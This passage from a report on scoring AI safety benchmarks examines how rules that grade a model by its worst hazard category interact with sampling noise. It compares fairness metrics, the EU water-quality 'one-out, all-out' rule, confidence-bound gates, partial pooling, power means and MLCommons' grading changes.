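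They compare two standard ways of finding the error bar. The delta method combines each component's standard error with how much the overall score would change if that component changed slightly. In an equally weighted average of three components, a change in one moves the score by a third as much. With a minimum, a slight change in the lowest component moves the score by the same amount, and slight changes in the others have no effect. If one component is clearly lowest, the error bar is therefore that component's own, and correlations with the others don't affect it.

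This calculation fails when two components tie for the lowest value, because the delta method needs a single rate of change. If one of the tied components falls, the minimum falls with it, but if that component rises, the minimum stays at the other's value.

The bootstrap avoids that calculation by drawing many new samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. The spread of the results gives the error bar. But at a tie, the standard bootstrap may give the wrong spread no matter how many test cases there are.

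Sokolov and colleagues created near ties by disturbing the models' inputs more strongly until the robustness and accuracy scores crossed. The bootstrap error bar was 27% narrower than the delta method's for one model and 23% narrower for the other. This doesn't show which error bar was right. Neither method is guaranteed to work at an exact tie, so the researchers treat the disagreement as a sign of instability. They advise checking each component's error bar or using methods designed for such scores.

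Many ties make the problem easier to see. Suppose K categories have the same true rate and independent, normally distributed errors with a known standard error. An ordinary 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the worst observed rate. It covers the true rate unless the worst category's error is larger than that. The chance of coverage is

0.975ᴷ − 0.025ᴷ

The error bar contains the model's true rate 95% of the time with two categories, 74% with 12 and 22% with 60. Even with two, nearly all of the misses overestimate the rate, whereas an ordinary error bar should miss equally often on either side.

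Whether two categories are close to a tie depends on the number of prompts as well as their true rates. If the true rates are 4% and 2%, the measured difference has a standard error of 2.4 points with 100 prompts in each category, so either one could easily come out worse. With 10,000 prompts in each, the standard error is 0.24 points, and the category with the 4% rate will almost certainly come out worse.

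### The same bias in fairness research

Researchers who ask whether a model works equally well for different groups of people face a similar problem. They often report the accuracy of the worst group or the gap between the best and the worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures, including the gap and the ratio between the best and worst groups, and the variance across groups.

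One study simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups, with true accuracy spread evenly between a chosen minimum and 90%. It repeated each simulation 1,000 times. On average, all six measures overstated the differences between groups, and the bias grew as the same people were divided into more groups.

Chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst observed accuracy. In the same kind of simulation, if 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 90%, the expected gap is about 21 points. With five groups of 1,000, it is about 2 points. The gap is more biased than the worst score because chance lowers the worst score and also raises the best one.

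For the variance, Lum and colleagues give an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

They could therefore correct the estimate by subtracting the second term. The bootstrap error bars needed another correction, because the bootstrap starts from rates that already contain sampling error and then adds about the same amount again. When 100 simulated groups had equal true performance, the 95% error bars missed the true variance in all 1,000 runs, even after the first correction. When the groups differed, the uncorrected error bars contained it in 10.4% to 15.4% of runs. With both corrections, they contained it in 93.0% to 99.7% of runs. These figures are for the variance, not the worst group, but resampling adds sampling error a second time there too.

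The correction can change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data. Without the correction, the model seemed to correctly identify high earners more often in some races and age groups than in others. With the correction, the data were also consistent with no difference, so the test was too small to show whether the model treated the groups equally.

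It is still worth looking at the worst group, because common fairness measures may hide biases against small minorities. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) recommends it for this reason. The paper acknowledges that combining attributes such as race and age creates very small groups, and suggests adding tests of statistical significance. Evaluators often leave out or merge small groups, as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes. This reduces noise, but it can also hide the problem they were looking for.

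*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) weights each group's gap by the group's share of the people, so that a group with one member can't determine the whole result. This weighting makes less sense for hazards, because a category's share of the prompts may not reflect its severity.

*Stylized Meta-Album* also tests whether the worst group's score is a good guide to improving that score. The researchers chose training settings for image models by either the accuracy on the worst group or the average accuracy on the three worst, then measured the worst group's accuracy on new images. With 64 groups, choosing by the three worst gave a better result on five of six datasets. On pictures of birds, the worst group's accuracy was 94.2% with this method and 84.2% when choosing by the worst group alone. Most of the other differences were smaller, and some were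 within the margin of error.

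## What happened when Europe graded its waters by the worst element?

The European Union has applied a lowest-grade rule to its lakes, rivers and coastal waters for about two decades. Its Water Framework Directive, a law from 2000, requires member states to rate the ecological status of each body of surface water as high, good, moderate, poor or bad. States must restore any water rated below good, originally by 2015 and now by 2027.

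The class depends mainly on four groups of organisms, which the directive calls biological quality elements. They are phytoplankton (algae drifting in the water), larger plants and the algae that grow on surfaces, invertebrates living on the bottom, and fish. Under the "one-out, all-out" rule, a lake takes the class of its worst element. A lake whose fish are rated poor is therefore classed as poor, even if every other element is rated high.

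Chemical status has only two grades, good and below good. Loga and Przeździecki (2021), in *Uncertainty of chemical status in surface waters*, explain that water is good only if all 45 priority substances stay within their limits for both the yearly average and the highest single reading. Each substance is therefore a pass/fail gate. The paper cites a European assessment in which 40% of surface waters had good or better ecological status and 38% had good chemical status.

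### The precautionary reason

The directive doesn't specify how to combine several biological elements. Moe, Solheim and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, trace the one-out, all-out rule to official guidance from 2005, which recommended it to apply the precautionary principle. The idea is that damage to one part of an ecosystem indicates a problem with the whole.

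Different organisms can also reveal different problems. One group may respond to excess nutrients and another to damaged habitat, so a good result for the first doesn't rule out habitat damage. Averaging the results could hide the only sign of that damage.

If a healthy lake is mistakenly graded below good, the state may spend money on restoration that the lake doesn't need, and if a damaged lake is graded good, the damage may continue.

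### Four rules for ten Polish lakes

Moe and colleagues compared the rule with three alternatives, using data collected in 2009 from ten lakes in Poland's river Wel catchment. They treated plants and attached algae as separate elements, making five in all. The first alternative was to take the worst of four elements, leaving out invertebrates because their index was less well established. The second was to number the classes from 1 for high to 5 for bad and average them. The third was a weighted average, with 10% of the weight on invertebrates and 22.5% on each other element.

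| Lake | Invertebrates | Other four elements | Worst element | Worst without invertebrates | Average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiełpińskie | Moderate | High, high, good, moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Dąbrowa Mała | Poor | High, high, moderate, poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate | Good |
| Grądy | Bad | Good, moderate, poor, poor | Bad | Poor | Poor | Moderate |
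| Zarybinek | Poor | Moderate, moderate, poor, poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Under the one-out, all-out rule, all ten lakes were classed below good and needed restoration. Leaving out the invertebrates raised the class of two lakes, but neither reached good. Averaging raised the class of nine lakes, two of them to good. With the weighted average, a third lake, Dąbrowa Mała, also reached good.

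The official guidance allows states to leave out an element that is too variable or otherwise unreliable. But that element may be the one in most danger, and Moe and colleagues warn that states may eventually stop monitoring an element they routinely exclude.

Averaging uses all the data, but it can hide low grades for the most sensitive organisms. Kiełpińskie gets a good grade on average although its plants and invertebrates are graded only moderate, so the state would have no duty to improve them.

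The weighted average depends on the choice of weights. For Dąbrowa Mała, the plain average is (1 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 2.6, which rounds to moderate. The weighted average is 0.225 × (1 + 1 + 3 + 4) + 0.10 × 4 = 2.425, which rounds to good, even though the phytoplankton are also poor. Moe and colleagues point out that someone could manipulate the weights to get the result they want. They don't recommend any one rule, but call for future guidance to consider alternatives and explain how to set weights.

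Other researchers have tried medians and decision trees. In every comparison that Moe and colleagues cite, the alternative gave a class that was the same as or better than the class under the official one-out, all-out rule. Many of these researchers thought the official rule too strict. For example, it classed Estonia's two largest lakes as moderate, while experts' more subjective estimates suggested they were good.

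### Would the lakes get the same grade again?

Moe and colleagues also simulated sampling the lakes again. For each element in each lake, they drew 10,000 new values from a normal distribution centered on the measured one, and counted how often the lake's class changed. They repeated this with two and three times as much noise. Only three elements had enough repeated samples to estimate the noise, so they assumed noise levels for invertebrates and fish.

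The four rules did not differ significantly in how often they changed a lake's class, but they did differ in the direction. Both averages lowered the class significantly less often than one-out, all-out did, and the plain average raised it more often. Adding noise significantly increased the number of changes under the two worst-element rules but not under the averages. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which chance errors make the worst result look worse.

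Noise matters most near the boundary between two classes. In Lake Zarybinek, the phytoplankton scored 0.39, which is poor but just below the 0.4 where moderate begins, and more than 40% of the simulated samples fell into a different class. Moe and colleagues suggest that a report could describe such a result as 60% poor and 40% moderate instead of choosing one class.

The simulation measures how repeatable each rule is, not how accurate. It counts a lake as correctly classified if the new sample gives the same class as the original data under the same rule, so the "correct" class for Dąbrowa Mała is poor under one-out, all-out and good under the weighted average. The study doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

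### Measuring more can lower the grade

Under one-out, all-out, measuring another element can lower a lake's class but never raise it. Someone who measured only the fish and phytoplankton in Lake Kiełpińskie would rate it high. Adding the attached algae would lower the class to good, and then adding the plants would lower it to moderate, with no change in the water.

The lower grade may be more accurate, because an extra element can reveal damage that the others don't show. But each extra element also adds a chance of a false alarm, as with hazard categories.

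Caroni, Bund and colleagues (2013) studied this effect with simulated and monitoring data in *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters*. According to Moe and colleagues, the data included Swedish lakes with two to four measured elements. One-out, all-out was the strictest rule and the most likely to rate a water below good. It gave acceptable results when the elements responded to different pressures and the measurements were not too uncertain.

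Adding elements was especially problematic when they all responded to the same pressure. If five elements all mainly reflect excess nutrients, grading by the worst one is like measuring the same problem five times and keeping the worst reading. The state is more likely to learn something new from an added element that reflects a different pressure.

The rule therefore gives governments a reason to measure less. A state that skips an element saves money and may get a better grade. Likewise, a chemical that nobody measures can't make the water fail. Loga and Przeździecki expect countries such as Poland to economize on monitoring because of the cost of testing for a growing list of substances. They also cite other researchers who suggest that no water in the EU would have good chemical status if the list were long enough. None of this shows that a government has deliberately left out a measurement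 to improve a grade.

### Why chemical grades are wrong in both directions

Although the worst-element rule tends to make grades too low, chemical grades can also be too high. States are supposed to measure each priority substance at least 12 times a year, but concentrations change with the river's flow and with pollution discharges. Clean water can therefore fail if it is sampled on unusually dirty days, and polluted water can pass if the samples miss a brief peak.

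Very low concentrations cause errors in both directions too. If an amount is too small for a laboratory to measure reliably, EU rules require the laboratory to record half the smallest amount it can measure reliably. That is too high if the substance is absent, and too low if the true amount is just under what the laboratory can measure.

Loga and Przeździecki estimated the chance of such errors from Polish monitoring data for 2016 to 2018, which covered 1,218 to 1,715 river water bodies and 199 to 266 lakes each year. For each substance, they fitted probability distributions to the readings and estimated the chance that the true value was on the other side of the limit. They then judged each water body by its least certain relevant substance, and counted the water body as probably misclassified if that substance's chance of error was above 50%.

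By this measure, about 25% of the rivers and 30% of the lakes rated good may have been below good. About 20% of the rivers and lakes rated below good may have been good. These percentages are shares of two different groups, so we can't tell from them which error was more common overall.

If the estimates for single substances are right, using the least certain substance to estimate the chance that a grade is wrong tends to understate errors among waters rated good and overstate them among waters rated below good. A good grade is wrong if even one substance truly exceeds its limit, so the chance of error is at least as high as for the least certain substance. A grade below good is wrong only if every substance that appeared to exceed its limit is truly within it, so the chance of error is no higher than for the most certain of those substances.

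Some estimates for single substances are also surprising. In one lake, six readings of benzo(a)pyrene, a toxic pollutant, averaged 0.00016 micrograms per liter, just under the limit of 0.00017. The method gave an 81% chance that the good grade was wrong. If an average is equally likely to be too high or too low, an average under the limit should mean a chance of error below 50%. The results therefore depend heavily on the distributions fitted to a few readings, and nobody checked the results against the waters' true status.

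### Reporting progress without changing the rule

A state can improve several elements without improving a lake's overall class. According to Loga and Przeździecki, when a body of water failed on chemicals, reports to the Commission left out how many substances had exceeded their limits, which ones they were, and by how much.

The EU addressed this problem in 2026 but kept the rule. *Directive (EU) 2026/805 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) notes that some biological elements have improved, and that long-standing contamination with mercury and other persistent pollutants masks some progress on chemicals. It calls for common indicators that would show each element's status separately and allow comparisons between countries. These would appear alongside the one-out, all-out result without changing it.

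The directive lets the Commission adopt these indicators but doesn't define them. It also requires states to publish their available monitoring data every three years for biological elements and every two years for chemicals, but the status grades stay on a six-year cycle. The directive took effect in May 2026, and WAM's *New legislation enters into force to strengthen protection of water in EU* (2026) reports that states have until December 22, 2027, to bring their laws into line.

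Another weakness of the lowest-grade rule is that results outside the worst category can decline without affecting the grade. The 2026 directive addresses this by counting a fall of one class in any element as deterioration, even if the overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts. With some exceptions, states must prevent such deterioration, so they must keep a lake's plants from falling a class even if its fish are already in poor condition.

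The directive also moves pollutants that matter only in particular river basins from ecological status to chemical status. A river that exceeds the limit for one of these pollutants could get a better ecological grade and a worse chemical one without any change in the water. The directive therefore specifies that the move alone does not count as deterioration.

The Commission is considering further changes. In December 2025 it announced a revision of the Water Framework Directive to make critical raw materials easier to obtain, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *Commission skipped due process in revising water law* (2026), a statement from one of the groups opposing the plan. The groups complained to the EU's ombudswoman that the Commission had decided this before gathering evidence. Their complaint concerns mining and consultation and doesn't address how to combine the elements.

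### Differences between lakes and AI models

The precautionary argument is stronger for lakes than for AI models. A lake's plants, invertebrates and fish belong to one ecosystem, so harm to one can be a warning about the others. A model that often defames people, however, may still be very safe on weapons. An evaluator could defend the lowest-grade rule for models with a different argument, that each hazard matters separately.

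The measurements also differ. Ecologists rely on a few sampling sites and surveys, and conditions vary with the season. An AI evaluator can usually reduce chance errors much more easily by adding prompts. A benchmark may also have many more categories than the five elements in the Polish study, so the study's error rates can't be applied to it.

Ecologists compare a lake with the condition they would expect without human disturbance, whereas the reference model in an AI benchmark may itself be unsafe. However, a benchmark normally tests every model on the same categories, while the elements measured can differ from lake to lake. Adding a category would make new grades harder to compare with old ones, but models tested on the new version would still face the same categories.

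## How can a rule stay strict without being driven by noise?

Requiring a model to pass every category catches a model with one dangerous weakness, but when categories have few test items, it also fails some safe models by chance. An evaluator can keep the strict rule and handle the uncertainty better, or switch to an average that gives extra weight to bad results. Both options reduce the noise, but either can hide problems.

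### Grading on a confidence bound

Three unsafe responses in 100 and 30 in 1,000 are both a rate of 3%, but the second result is much stronger evidence that the true rate is near 3%. An evaluator can account for this with a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, which is the true rate at which a sample would have this few unsafe responses, or fewer, only 5% of the time. The bound is about 7.6% for three in 100 and 4.0% for 30 in 1,000. If the evaluator compares it with a 5% limit, only the second result passes.

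By contrast, an evaluator who uses the lower bound fails a model only when its result would be surprising for a model within the limit. The table shows what each choice means for a 5% limit in one category of 100 prompts.

| Figure that must be within 5% | Most unsafe responses allowed | Chance of failing a model with a true rate of 2% | Chance of passing a model with a true rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
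| Upper bound | 1 | 60% | 0.2% |
| Observed rate | 5 | 1.5% | 18% |
| Lower bound | 9 | Practically 0 | 72% |

Using the upper bound requires the developer to show that the model is safe, while using the lower bound leaves the public with the risk from uncertainty, because the model passes unless the evaluator can show that it is dangerous. The three rules agree more often as the number of prompts grows.

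The cost of each mistake can help decide how much evidence to require. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as needlessly delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, testing must bring those odds down to 1 in 100. Each safe response multiplies the odds by

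(1 − unsafe rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)

If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a violation. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, it needs 9,204.

Upper bounds can mislead when people use them as estimates. A category with no unsafe responses in 100 has an upper bound of about 3%, while a category with 15 in 1,000 has an upper bound of about 2.3%. A developer who ranked categories by this bound would start repairs in the category with no known violations, although it may only need more testing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue similarly in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using 95% upper bounds to be conservative may backfire in later predictions and decisions, and that it is better to state prior knowledge openly and include it in the estimate.

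### How many clean prompts does a gate need?

A model with a true rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of giving no unsafe responses to n independent prompts. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound after a clean test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Kaur applies this to existing benchmarks. No violations in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%.

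Showing that a failure rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 prompts with no failures. It takes about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%, the limit suggested earlier for an attacker who makes 100 attempts. Each category needs its own prompts, so a benchmark with twelve categories would need about 360,000 to support the 0.01% limit in all of them. A small test can miss rare failures. According to Kaur, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance of a clean record on 520 prompts.

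Similar prompts raise the requirement further. Suppose the prompts come in groups of ten versions of the same request, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in a group. The variance correction from the section on noise would multiply the number of prompts needed for a 0.1% limit by 1.9, to about 5,700. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the true rate vary between groups. With the same assumptions, that model gives about 4,300.

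Clean-test bounds also don't combine well. If a model has no failures on 3,000 prompts in each of twelve categories, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% in every category, and averaging those bounds also gives 0.1%. But pooling all 36,000 prompts gives an upper bound of about 0.008% for the average rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

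### Requiring every category to pass

If each of twelve categories is tested at a 5% error rate, a dangerous model has at most a 5% chance of passing overall. It has to pass all twelve tests, including the one for the category where it is dangerous, and that test has at most a 5% chance of passing it.

Suppose a product must meet several standards. Each property is tested at level α, the accepted chance of passing a property that misses its standard, and the product is accepted only if it passes every test. The overall chance of accepting a product that misses at least one standard is then at most α, even if the measurements are correlated. Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. One example is upholstery fabric, which had nine standards covering properties such as strength, colorfastness and flammability. Statisticians now call this procedure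 an intersection-union test.

The more familiar Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. With five tests and an overall level of 0.05, each test uses a level of 0.01 (Dobson and Murphy, 2022, *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests*). The correction is useful when one mistaken result is enough to cause an overall error. It isn't necessary here, because a model that passes one category by mistake still fails overall if it fails another.

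Berger found that the chance of a false pass is highest when one property just misses its standard and all the others are very good. In a safety benchmark, this would be a model like Model A but with a weapons rate just above 5%. A model just over the limit in all twelve categories would be far less likely to pass, because it would have to pass all twelve tests by chance.

This protection makes false fails more likely. Suppose Model B, whose true rate is 3% in every category, must have an upper bound of at most 5% in all twelve. With 1,000 prompts per category, it has a 94% chance of passing any one category but only about a 46% chance of passing them all. With 2,000 prompts per category, its chance of passing all twelve rises to about 98%.

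Gates that allow no violations are even harder to pass. A model with a true violation rate of 0.01%, a tenth of a 0.1% limit, has a 74% chance of producing no violations on 2,995 prompts in one category, but only about a 3% chance of doing so in all twelve. Allowing a few violations gives such a model a better chance of passing, if the evaluator adds enough prompts to keep the chance of a false pass at 5%.

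| Unsafe responses allowed per category | Prompts needed per category | Chance that the model passes one category | Chance that it passes all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 3% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 36% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% | 73% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% | 91% |

A clean-record gate therefore needs the fewest prompts but rejects most models that are well within the limit. Combining the tests differently may not help much. Berger cites a 1952 result by Erich Lehmann that, under certain conditions, no other test in a broad class gives the same protection with a lower chance of a false fail. The tests in this class are sensible in that a better result never turns a pass into a fail.

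### Borrowing data from other categories

Partial pooling estimates each category's rate partly from its own data and partly from the other categories. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a version of this method from survey statistics. In its simplest form, the estimate for category i is

γᵢ × observed rate + (1 − γᵢ) × shared rate

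where

γᵢ = σ² / (σ² + dᵢ)

Here σ² is the variance of the true rates across categories, and dᵢ is the sampling variance of category i's observed rate. A category with little data has a large dᵢ, so its estimate moves further toward the shared rate.

Suppose the shared rate is 2%, the true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each observed rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, as it would with 100 prompts at a true rate of 2%. Then γ is 1 / (1 + 1.96), or about 0.34. A category that reaches 6% by bad luck gets an estimate of about 3.4%, which passes a 5% gate and avoids a false fail. But a category whose true and observed rates are both 8% gets an estimate of about 4.0%, so it also passes. With 1,000 prompts, γ would be 0.84 and the second category's estimate would be 7.0%, so the model would fail.

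Very large failures are harder to hide, partly because they make the categories look more different. If a test with 100 prompts per category gave Model A's exact rates, and the evaluator estimated σ² from them, the estimated rate for weapons would still be about 14%. The danger is greatest for moderate failures in small categories.

Kawano and colleagues tested their methods on a benchmark with 34 task types and on human-rated conversations. Their estimates were more accurate than ones based only on each category's own data. But they warn that a poor model of how categories are related does the most harm in small categories, where estimates rely most on data from other categories. One of their methods uses data mainly from within groups of related categories, so an estimate for firearms could draw more on explosives than on defamation. They also developed a way to check, from the test data,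 how much using other categories' data improves the estimates.

Moving noisy estimates toward an average can hide real differences. Medicare, the US public health insurance program, did this on its Hospital Compare website, which estimated death rates after heart attacks and moved the estimates for small hospitals toward the national average of about 15%. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) examined 377,615 cases from 4,289 hospitals. It found that small hospitals as a group clearly had higher death rates, though few had enough patients to show this individually.

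George and colleagues call the belief that such adjustments can do no harm an illusion. They recommend moving each hospital's estimate toward those of hospitals similar in size and other relevant characteristics, and checking whether a group's estimates add up to its actual results. An AI evaluator could do the same for small or highly technical hazard categories. But checking the totals would be much less likely to reveal a failure in only one category, because the group's total might barely change.

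Another way to reduce noise is to combine many automated labels with a few human ones. Kawano and colleagues start from an estimate of this kind:

average automated label + average difference between human and automated labels

Suppose software flags 4% of 10,000 weapons responses as unsafe. Human experts check a random 200 of these responses and flag one percentage point fewer than the software did, so the corrected estimate is 3%. If the software's only mistakes are false alarms on 1% of responses, the standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 for the human labels alone. This method corrects the software's bias without using data from other hazards, but it can't correct for a narrow choice of prompts.

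The sample that people check also has to be random, or the evaluator has to know each response's chance of selection and correct for it. In a simulation by Kawano and colleagues, responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample. Treating that sample as random made the estimates biased, and the bias persisted as the sample grew.

### Retesting the worst category

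A retest on fresh prompts corrects the winner's curse, because the prompts that made a category look worst no longer count toward its rate. The evaluator should grade the category on the new results alone, since combining them with the old ones would keep part of the bias.

Suppose a model fails a 5% gate only if the same category exceeds the limit twice, on different sets of 100 prompts. For a model with a true rate of 2% in all twelve categories, this cuts the chance of a false fail from 17% to about 0.3%. But a category with a true rate of 8% has an 18% chance of passing each test, and it now needs to pass only one of the two, so the chance of a false pass rises from 18% to 33%.

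A larger retest makes a dangerous category less likely to pass by luck, but it doesn't make the category more likely to be retested. With 1,000 fresh prompts, a category with a true rate of 8% would almost certainly fail the retest, but 18% of the time it would never be retested. If the evaluator instead retested every category with an observed rate above 3%, the dangerous category would go without a retest only about 4% of the time. The other eleven categories would have an average of about 1.6 unnecessary retests in total, if their true rates are 2%.

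Retesting only the worst category can also hide a failure. If that category does well on the retest, the model may pass even though the real problem is in a different category. Publishing both rounds of results would show which categories were tested only once. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance so that a developer can't keep asking for retests until the model passes.

### Setting a minimum category size

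A minimum size prevents categories with very little data from deciding the grade. One way to set it is to require enough prompts that a model with no failures would pass. With a 5% limit and a 95% upper bound, the minimum is 59 prompts, because no failures in 58 prompts still leaves the bound slightly above 5%. With a 1% limit, the minimum is 299. A good model needs more prompts than this to have a reasonable chance of passing, as Model B's results show.

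How the evaluator treats categories with too few prompts matters as much as where the minimum is set. If the evaluator leaves small categories out, a model can pass without evidence about hazards that are expensive to test, such as biological weapons. Merging small categories with larger ones can hide a bad result. One model had a 6% rate for explosives, but combining explosives with firearms gave a 3% rate for weapons. Marking the category "not assessed" avoids both problems, and for a severe hazard the evaluator can withhold an overall pass until there are enough prompts.

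### Averages that emphasize bad results

The geometric mean of safety scores barely penalizes Model A for its 20% violation rate on weapons, and A still leads Model B by 98.0 to 97.0. That rate would have to rise to about 29% before B overtook A.

The geometric mean responds to proportional differences, and 80 isn't proportionally far below 99.8. In Caperna's example, a country scores 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. A one-point gain in sanitation raises the geometric mean by 20.4%, while the same gain in water raises it only 4.1%. For Model A, by contrast, a small improvement on weapons counts only about 1.25 times as much as an equal improvement elsewhere.

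The quadratic mean of the violation rates is stricter. It squares each rate, averages the squares and takes the square root. A gets √((20² + 11 × 0.2²) / 12), or about 5.8%, and B gets 3%, so B ranks first. A small reduction in A's weapons rate counts 100 times as much as the same reduction in another category, because the weapons rate is 100 times as high.

The ordinary and quadratic means both belong to a family called power means:

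Mₚ = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₖᵖ) / K)^(1/p)

where v₁ to vₖ are the rates in the K categories. An exponent p of 1 gives the ordinary average and 2 gives the quadratic mean. As p increases, the result approaches the worst rate. Models A and B tie at an exponent of about 1.3, and B ranks first at any higher exponent.

The exponent also determines how high one category's failure rate can be in a model that passes. With K categories, an exponent of p and a pass mark of T for the power mean, no category's rate can exceed K^(1/p) × T. For twelve categories and a pass mark of 3%, that ceiling is 36% with the ordinary average, 10.4% with the quadratic mean and 4.9% with an exponent of 5. An evaluator using an exponent of 5 could therefore pass Model B and still guarantee that no category is above 5%, which is impossible with the ordinary average.

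Higher exponents bring back some of the noise. For a model with a true rate of 2% in twelve categories of 100 prompts, the quadratic mean of the observed rates averages about 2.4%, while the worst observed rate averages 4.5%. An exponent of 5 would give an average between the two. For the quadratic mean, the evaluator can remove most of the bias by subtracting v(1 − v) / (n − 1) from each squared rate before averaging, where v is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. Lum and colleagues used the same kind of correction for the variance between groups.

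Another option is to average only the worst k categories. With k = 3, A gets (20 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 6.8% and B gets 3%. B does better for any k up to 7, but A does better from 8 onward because its average then includes enough 0.2% categories to fall below 3%. In the example with a true rate of 2% everywhere, the worst three average about 3.7%, so chance still inflates the result, but less than it inflates the single worst rate.

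A rule that averages the worst three categories can still pass a model with one serious failure. If the average must be no more than 3%, a model could pass with a failure rate of 9% in one category and 0% in the other two. As with leximin, splitting a bad category in two can also make the result worse, because both halves may be among the worst three.

The error bar on any of these averages should account for correlations between categories. Sokolov and colleagues simulated an overall score whose components came from the same test cases. When they treated the components' errors as independent, their 95% error bars contained the true score between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time. Using the same resampled cases for every component narrowed that range to between 94.1% and 97.1%.

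### Penalizing uneven results

A further approach is to take an average and adjust it for how uneven the results are. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), in *A new class of composite indicators*, propose the penalized power mean:

Mₚ × (1 ± pS²)^(1/p)

Here S² measures the spread of the results after dividing each by their power mean and applying a transformation that depends on p. The sign is minus when higher values are better and plus when lower values are better. At an exponent of 1, the formula simplifies to

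average ± variance / average

This is the Mazziotta-Pareto index, which Italy's statistical agency already uses.

On safety scores, the penalty lowers Model A's result by only 0.3 points. A gets 97.8 and B, whose scores are all equal, gets 97.0, so A still ranks first. Mariani and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every score never increases S² and can reduce it. Safety scores near 100 have a small spread relative to their average, so the penalty is small.

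On violation rates, the same formula gives A 18.0% and B 3%, which is the order a critic of averages would want. But it can penalize a model for improving or reward it for getting worse. If A eliminated all its violations outside weapons, its result would rise from 18.0% to 20%, because its rates would become more uneven. If every one of its rates rose by one percentage point, its result would fall to 13.4%. The formula is therefore unsuitable for violation rates like A's.

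Mariani and colleagues tested their method on the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, for 189 countries. The penalty made the rankings less sensitive to the choice of exponent. Relative to their averages, the index's components vary much more than safety scores near 100 do, so this result doesn't show that the penalty would be useful in a safety benchmark.

### Strictness and noise compared

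The table gives each rule's results for Models A and B, calculated from their true rates, then shows how chance affects a model with a true rate of 2% in all twelve categories. Each category has 100 prompts unless otherwise noted. Partial pooling uses the assumptions in the example above.

| Rule or repair | Models A and B, from true rates | Can good categories offset a bad one? | Effect of chance on the 2% model |
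|---|---|---|---|
| Worst observed rate | 20% and 3% | No | Averages 4.5%; 17% chance of failing a 5% gate |
| Upper bound within 5% in every category | A fails, B passes with enough prompts | No | Almost always fails |
| 5% gate with failures retested | A fails, B passes | No | 0.3% chance of failing |
| At least 1,000 prompts per category | 20% and 3% | No, but hazards with too few prompts get no grade | Worst rate averages 2.8% |
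| Worst rate after partial pooling | 20% and 3% | Yes, when a category has little data | Worst estimate averages 2.9% |
| Mean of the worst three | 6.8% and 3% | Partly | Averages 3.7% |
| Quadratic mean of violation rates | 5.8% and 3% | Partly | Averages 2.4% |
| Geometric mean of safety scores | 98.0 and 97.0 | Almost as much as in an ordinary average | Averages 98.0 |
| Penalized mean of safety scores, exponent 1 | 97.8 and 97.0 | Almost as much as in an ordinary average | Averages 98.0 |

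## How did the MLCommons benchmark change its rule, and what difference does it make?

MLCommons used the lowest-grade rule in version 0.5 of its benchmark (April 2024) and switched to the pooled rate in version 1.0, called AILuminate (December 2024). The prompts, the judge and the cut-offs changed too, so comparing the published grades from the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. However, the published cut-offs make it possible to work out some of the grades under the other rule.

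| Version 0.5 grade | Unsafe responses | Version 1.0 grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.1% or less | Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Moderate-low | At most half the reference rate | Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Moderate | Similar to the reference rate | Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times |
| Moderate-high | 2 to 4 times | Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times |
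| High risk | 4 times or more | Poor | 3 times or more |

### The lowest of seven grades

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark was a trial version for general-purpose chatbots in English (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Its designers listed 13 hazard categories and wrote tests for seven of them. They created 43,090 prompts by combining 725 sentence fragments, such as a phrase about making a bomb, with templates such as "I want to know how to".

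Three open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters served as references. The reference rate in each category was the highest violation rate among the three, so none of them could get a grade below moderate in any category. At least three of the 13 tested models were therefore certain to get an overall grade of moderate or better.

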